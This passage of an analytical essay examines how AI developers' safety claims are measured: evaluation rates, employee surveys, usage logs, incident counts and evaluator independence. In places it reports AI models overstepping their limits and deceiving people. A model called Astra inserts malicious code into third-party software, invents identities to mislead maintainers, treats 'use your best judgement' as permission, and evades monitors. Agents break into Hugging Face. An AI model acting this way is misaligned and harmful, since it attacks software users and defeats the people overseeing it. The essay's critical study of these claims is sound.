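|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation using 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks | Simulated security exercise |
| What counted | Flags for serious misbehaviour | Completed attacks on software outside the exercise's scope |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 flags | 6.3% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 flags | 29.2% of runs |
| Astra's rate divided by Sol's | 0.47 | 4.6 |

In AISI's simulation, Astra inserted malicious code into software that other people would later install. It invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. After AISI clarified in the instructions what was in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

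Both results can be correct. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary coding tasks gives a model a real incentive to attack somebody else's software. OpenAI's 54,218 tasks would then include about five of these. At the rates AISI measured, we would expect one or two attacks from Astra and probably none from Sol, a difference that would be hard to notice among dozens of other flags. OpenAI's test is a better guide to how a model behaves in ordinary office work, while AISI's is a better guide to the rare situations in which a model could do the most damage.

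AISI's figure has weaknesses too. AISI switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, so 29.2% is not the rate for the product on sale. Because the figure counts completed attacks, part of the increase may reflect greater skill at them rather than a greater tendency to attempt them. AISI said the main limitation was that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, although AISI thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside one.

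OpenAI had evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol in the settings it tested. But calling Astra "better aligned" is a claim about far more than those settings, and Astra behaved much worse than Sol in at least one setting that OpenAI's simulation hardly covered.

### When developers publish bad news

OpenAI and outside testers agree about what Astra can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. OpenAI announced that the model had reached "Critical", the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, also reported a sharp increase in hacking ability.

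In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest test so far. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol never broke in. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

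The network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects. It had no security staff to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about the product, but it doesn't contradict the finding about the model's abilities. AISI regards its results as a minimum.

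OpenAI has published other damaging findings. It said that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also disclosed that Sol was involved in two of 19 events revealed by an AISI cybersecurity test, though it added that the other 17 involved another company's models.

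Withholding a model costs a developer more than publishing a bad result. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* notes that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that ignored its own tests would have launched the model, so the suspension makes the results OpenAI publishes for other models somewhat more credible. It is weaker evidence for the credibility of results that would be expensive to act on and that nobody outside the company could discover.

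A developer can also benefit commercially from reporting that its model is dangerously good at hacking, because the warning tells customers how capable the model is. OpenAI opened its safety overview by calling Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and announced the Critical rating in the next sentence. A large developer may also welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Outsiders have interests too. Socket sells protection against the kind of attack that Astra carried out, and a government institute that studies AI risks can defend its budget more easily if those risks are large.

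These incentives are a reason to check alarming claims as carefully as reassuring ones, but they don't explain all the evidence. Customers gain nothing from a model that hides its reasoning, so OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI also questioned its own perfect score on the hacking test when it could have advertised the result. AISI underestimated the danger when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy.

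## Safety claims based on surveys, usage logs and incident reports

AI developers also base safety claims on what people tell them about a model, logs of how people use it, and reports of things going wrong. A developer that wants to know whether AI is speeding up its research can ask its researchers. A 2025 experiment shows why their answers may be wrong.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

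METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

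A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore have taken about 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believed that AI had saved 20% would have to think the task would have taken about 149 minutes unaided. People can remember roughly how long a job took but can only guess how long it would have taken another way.

The 19% figure is out of date because it describes tools from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a follow-up with later tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

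Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the time overall. But if the programmer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving.

METR has since returned to surveys, because they don't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Featured Research* lists a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR says there are reasons to doubt that the gain is so large.

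### Sixteen answers behind "very low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", based mainly on survey answers from 16 employees. It relied on the survey because Claude Opus 4.6 already scored near the top on most of the company's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show that the model lacked a dangerous ability. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, explains why the survey answers provide little evidence.

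The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show whether employees thought the chance was negligible or substantial. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

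Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Checking only the alarming answers could correct misreadings that led employees to overrate the model, but not those that led them to underrate it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

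One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR said it would be more accurate to report that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement. One answer out of 16 changes little, but Anthropic's wording treated a missing answer as a "no".

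The wording may also have influenced employees' answers. They read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor problems. It was more concerned that people misjudge how AI affects their work, and cited its own trial as a reason to doubt such judgments.

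Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as biology, though METR thought the assumption was probably right.

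### From "very low" to nearly twice as fast

By the time Anthropic published its second risk report in August, its best task-based tests were no longer informative because the models scored too high. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In February it had called this risk both "low" and "very low". Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

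According to the company's records, its staff merged eight times as much code a day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this increase that coding tools alone had more than doubled the output of individual researchers. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in work. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

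Employees' own estimates were much higher. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally well off if it gave up AI and its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The essay calls this very unlikely. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the newest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier.

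Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the figure of 12 as very weak evidence because it came from quick polls on the company's chat system. Speeding up each employee also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Ten researchers who can each prepare experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run them.

Anthropic said in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not seen a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR published its own findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 key staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number so that models from different years can be compared. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times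 as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

The result depends partly on when the analyst thinks growth sped up. Anthropic had made similar estimates in the spring from fewer recent models. If the trend changed with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. METR could include unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, so its estimate depended less on one or two releases.

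### Inferring the cause without an experiment

A faster trend could have causes other than AI. To test AI's effect directly, Anthropic would have had to make randomly chosen teams work without it for months. METR instead looked at what else could have sped up progress.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the steeper trend was that Anthropic had increased its computing power faster than before. More computing power usually produces a better model, so this alone could explain the trend. METR saw the company's figures and was confident that this had not happened. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae, but stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. It also thought other causes had played a large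 part in late 2025.

Ruling out computing power strengthens the case for AI as the cause only to the extent that no other important cause has been left out. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations earlier in the year. One was that Anthropic had built a much larger model, which would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster. Another was that models were learning general skills for working independently, which would raise their scores on many tests at once. Todd found other explanations more plausible than a large gain in researchers' productivity. METR's evidence on computing power weakens the larger-model explanation but not the general-skills one.

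Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if AI does little of the research.

Comparing teams that adopted AI at different times would give better evidence than a single trend for the whole company. The evidence would still be observational, and the teams most enthusiastic about AI may also have had the most promising projects. But if progress sped up in each team soon after it adopted AI, a company-wide change, such as a new training method, would be a less likely explanation.

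METR may also have overestimated the acceleration. The index mostly covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and success on those may not carry over to messier work. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, for example, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But METR could have underestimated the acceleration if AI is taking over research tasks faster than the index shows.

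METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the METR report at length. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased their findings. Team members still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the removed information.

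The missing evidence matters most for the claim about cause. Readers can compare the 1.9 figure with public test scores, at least for released models, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI. They have to treat the 80% as the opinion of experts who have seen the data. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

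Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

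Both reasons are plausible, and they apply to the same information. Rivals could learn which methods work best from the same evidence that would let outsiders test the causal claim. But a company that wanted to hide a weakness in its safety case could give the same explanation, and outsiders could not tell which motive was real. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had reason to care how investors read the report. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the thresholds in its safety policy.

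METR also reviewed the August risk report and compared the public version with a private one. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Whether the September and November statements conflict

The various estimates from August to November answer different questions.

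| Estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Below 2 | Pace of research compared with the same research without AI |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card (September) | No sustained doubling | Acceleration caused by AI |
| Staff polls, October | About 12 | Employees' estimates of their own productivity compared with working without AI |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Acceleration from all causes, without the newest unreleased models |
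| METR, November | 1.9 | Acceleration from all causes, including those models |

METR's November data are consistent with Anthropic's September statement but don't confirm it. METR's figure of 1.9 means that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it adds 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.4, which is more than a doubling.

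The size of AI's contribution also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025, so the pace of research then included some help from it. If AI was making research 20% faster then and has since sped it up by a further factor of 1.7, research is now about twice as fast as it would be without AI (1.2 × 1.7 = 2.04). The speedup from AI relative to last year would still be 1.7, which is below two.

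Thresholds in safety policies therefore need to state the comparison as well as the number. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Someone who reads "attributable to AI" strictly could reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

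More seriously, someone who followed only Anthropic's public statements would have learned in August and September that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but not how close it had come to doing so, or that the public risk report understated the acceleration.

### Users in distress

Unlike surveys, usage logs don't rely on people remembering or guessing what happened, but someone still has to decide what counts as a case.

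In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. About 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

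OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental-health professionals, but it defined the categories, built the system that searched the conversations and counted the results itself. It warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably because such conversations are so rare. The reported 0.15% could come from a true rate of 0.10% if the system caught 80% of the users at risk and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, or from a true rate of 0.30% if it missed half of the users at risk and wrongly flagged no one.

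The low percentage and the large absolute numbers also don't show whether ChatGPT harms people. People may turn to it because they are already distressed, and it may help some of them. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT, or at least how similar non-users fared. OpenAI published neither comparison.

OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in these conversations. This figure compares the models' replies rather than what happened to users. A user may receive a reply that meets every standard and still come to harm, and OpenAI's logs usually end when the user closes the conversation.

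### What the OpenAI–MIT trial randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025), by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, describes a randomised trial that came closer to measuring the effect on users. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

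People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Because the assignment was random, the topics probably caused these differences. The two voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

In the study's best-known finding, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, so this result is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more. The finding about voice among heavy users has a similar weakness, because participants were randomly assigned to use voice but chose how much to use it.

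All the groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. If every version had made people equally lonely, the groups would not have differed. A future trial could test whether heavy use causes loneliness, at least over the length of the trial, by assigning some people a daily time limit and letting others use the chatbot as much as they liked.

### What incident counts can show

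One well-documented incident can disprove a claim that something can't happen, even without a comparison group. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The incident shows that agents can carry out such an attack together during a test.

It is much harder to use incidents to estimate how often something happens. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, depending on the definition. Developers also rarely publish a denominator, such as the number of hours agents ran.

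Changes in detection and use can also make recorded incidents rise while the true rate per use falls, so a developer that improves its monitoring can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. In a made-up example, a developer records 20 incidents one year and 60 the next. Its monitors caught 20% of incidents in the first year and 40% in the second, so the true numbers were 100 and 150. If people used the system four times as much in the second year, the true rate per use fell by more than 60% while the recorded number tripled.

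Monitors can miss a great deal without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier that screens conversations for dangerous content. It also gave a less favourable assessment than before of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Deliberate attacks on the monitors can help estimate how much they miss. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises of this kind against the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. If testers plant 50 known violations and the monitors catch 40, analysts can use the 80% detection rate to correct the recorded count of violations. But this assumes that real violations are no better hidden than the planted ones.

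The absence of incidents can still be good evidence when people would have noticed them and had reason to report them. METR reasoned this way in its May review, when Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. If it could do so, many users would probably have found out, and some would have been eager to announce it.

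If there were only a 10% chance of hearing nothing about a model with that ability, hearing nothing would favour the model lacking the ability by a likelihood ratio of about 10. If someone were secretly using a model to plan an attack, the chance of hearing nothing might be 95% even if the model helped, so the ratio would be only about 1.05. The argument from public silence also doesn't apply to the unreleased models behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, because the public can't use them.

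## Whether outside evaluators remove the developer's influence

The public can't test an unreleased model, so it has to rely on outside evaluators. Some take the developer's money, and even those that refuse it need the developer's permission to test the model. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from factories in western India, where economists changed who hired the auditors and measured the effect.

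### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

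Gujarat's rules already included several of the usual safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges, which never competed for this work, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

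At the plants that kept hiring their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new system the share was about 6%, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

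The change makes a clean report much more informative. Suppose half of all readings are really over the limit and clean readings always pass. Under the old system, auditors would pass 29 of every 50 bad readings, so a clean reading would be only about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a bad one. Under the new system, they would pass about 6 of every 50 bad readings, so a clean reading would be about 8 times as likely to pass.

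Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that each change depends on the others. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings. Back-checks do little if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. An auditor chosen by lottery will skimp on measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

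Factories are also easier to audit than AI models. A second team can sample the discharge from the same outlet and check whether it gets a similar number. When two teams' scores for an AI model differ, the gap may only reflect differences in how they elicited the model's behavior, so it doesn't show that either team skewed its results.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it switched to charging issuers too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P before the switch, and the difference disappeared afterwards.

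S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. A general improvement in bonds can't explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout. The switch wasn't random, so something else at S&P could have changed that year. But its ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as we would expect if the fees were responsible.

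Being paid by issuers may have made S&P better informed as well as more lenient, because a company that hires an agency may also show it private information. The more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher profits, and after the change those agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults.

The rise at S&P was also modest compared with the false reports in Gujarat. One likely reason is that bond defaults are public, so an agency that rates its clients too generously will eventually be shown to be wrong, whereas nobody had been checking the reports in Gujarat.

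### Influence without a fee

Several AI evaluators refuse developers' money. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) takes no cash from companies that build the most advanced models or from their executives. But AVERI accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR also takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that developers have given it access and free model usage, both for testing and for its research and engineering. OpenAI, however, told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed AI companies about safety, that it had paid some private consultants for testing, though never on condition of a particular finding.

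Outside evaluators can replace a developer's fees with donations, but they still depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. The developer decides who gets access, what they may see, how long they have and whether they get access again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

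Even a cooperative developer can limit what evaluators find by giving them little time. Three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They first had two days on site and eventually six, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

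The developer can also limit what the evaluators publish. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR had more freedom in its November report on Anthropic, where it could at least say whether its conclusions about risk depended on redacted evidence. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers, METR let each company approve which of the company's own non-public evidence appeared but kept editorial control.

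A developer that controls which findings are published can bias a report even if the evaluator writes every word of it. Suppose an evaluator finds ten reassuring facts and ten worrying ones, and the developer withholds two of the reassuring facts and seven of the worrying ones as trade secrets. Everything in the public report is then true, but it contains eight reassuring facts and only three worrying ones.

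An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still criticise it. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave METR access to internal data later in the year. But this one case can't show how many evaluators soften their findings to protect their access, and those that do would have no reason to admit it.

### From a pledge to dismissals

Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed with a similar pledge to give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

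In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

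OpenAI disputes this account. It says an investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right.

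The dismissals could weaken later evaluations in either case. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which logs to read and which tests the company never ran. An employee who can't tell which conversations with METR are permitted has good reason to avoid all of them.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. The terms below come from the announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In METR's row, "reinforcement learning" means training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

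| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets the priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
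| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

The assessors may see training data, source code and unreleased models, far more than outsiders usually get. OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

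The programme still falls well short of what Altman promised. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee is unlikely to bring Apollo a complaint about OpenAI on those terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

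What evaluators assess matters as much as the access they get. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Favourable reports from all four would therefore support claims about particular training runs and tests, but not a general claim that OpenAI manages its risks well.

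Apollo's terms for publication are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

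### AEF-1 and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to define what makes an evaluator independent. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the Forum's standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist includes the question of whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

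AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) added conditions for evaluators who work inside companies: full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the developers. It also calls for each company to embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI's programme meets that last condition, but the ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal models is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

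Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry. He traces much of their funding to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. He also lists people who have moved between developers, charities and evaluators. After he published this post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded with a detailed attack on it.

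Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is that AEF-1's question about employment covers only the present. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is awaiting a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time. It supports this with a link to METR's disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. Bak-Coleman also says that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist doesn't mention the researcher's earlier job.

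Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets a competitor control an evaluator as long as the evaluator discloses the stake. His example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in 2025. He concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 could borrow a rule from two US heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

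He adds that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 does nothing about evaluators who hope to be invited back. The Forum does not appear to have answered these objections publicly.

These objections show what the standard allows, but they don't show that any evaluation was wrong. Bak-Coleman is not a neutral observer either, since he dismisses warnings that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". It isn't clear which way the money would bias evaluators. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if evaluators judge it favourably, but a donor who fears AI may prefer to fund organisations that find danger. Former employees of a developer may be loyal to it, or may have left because they were worried about it. Readers can only consider such ties if they know about them, so asking about the past four years and about pending job offers would be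 an easy improvement to AEF-1.

### The case for involving the developer

An evaluator that worked without the developer's help would often do a worse job. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains how much a result depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. On long hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness preserved important information from earlier steps. Performance on AISI's simulated hacking tasks improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the computing limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Outsiders may not know which settings suit a new model, so OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on how to get the best performance from its models.

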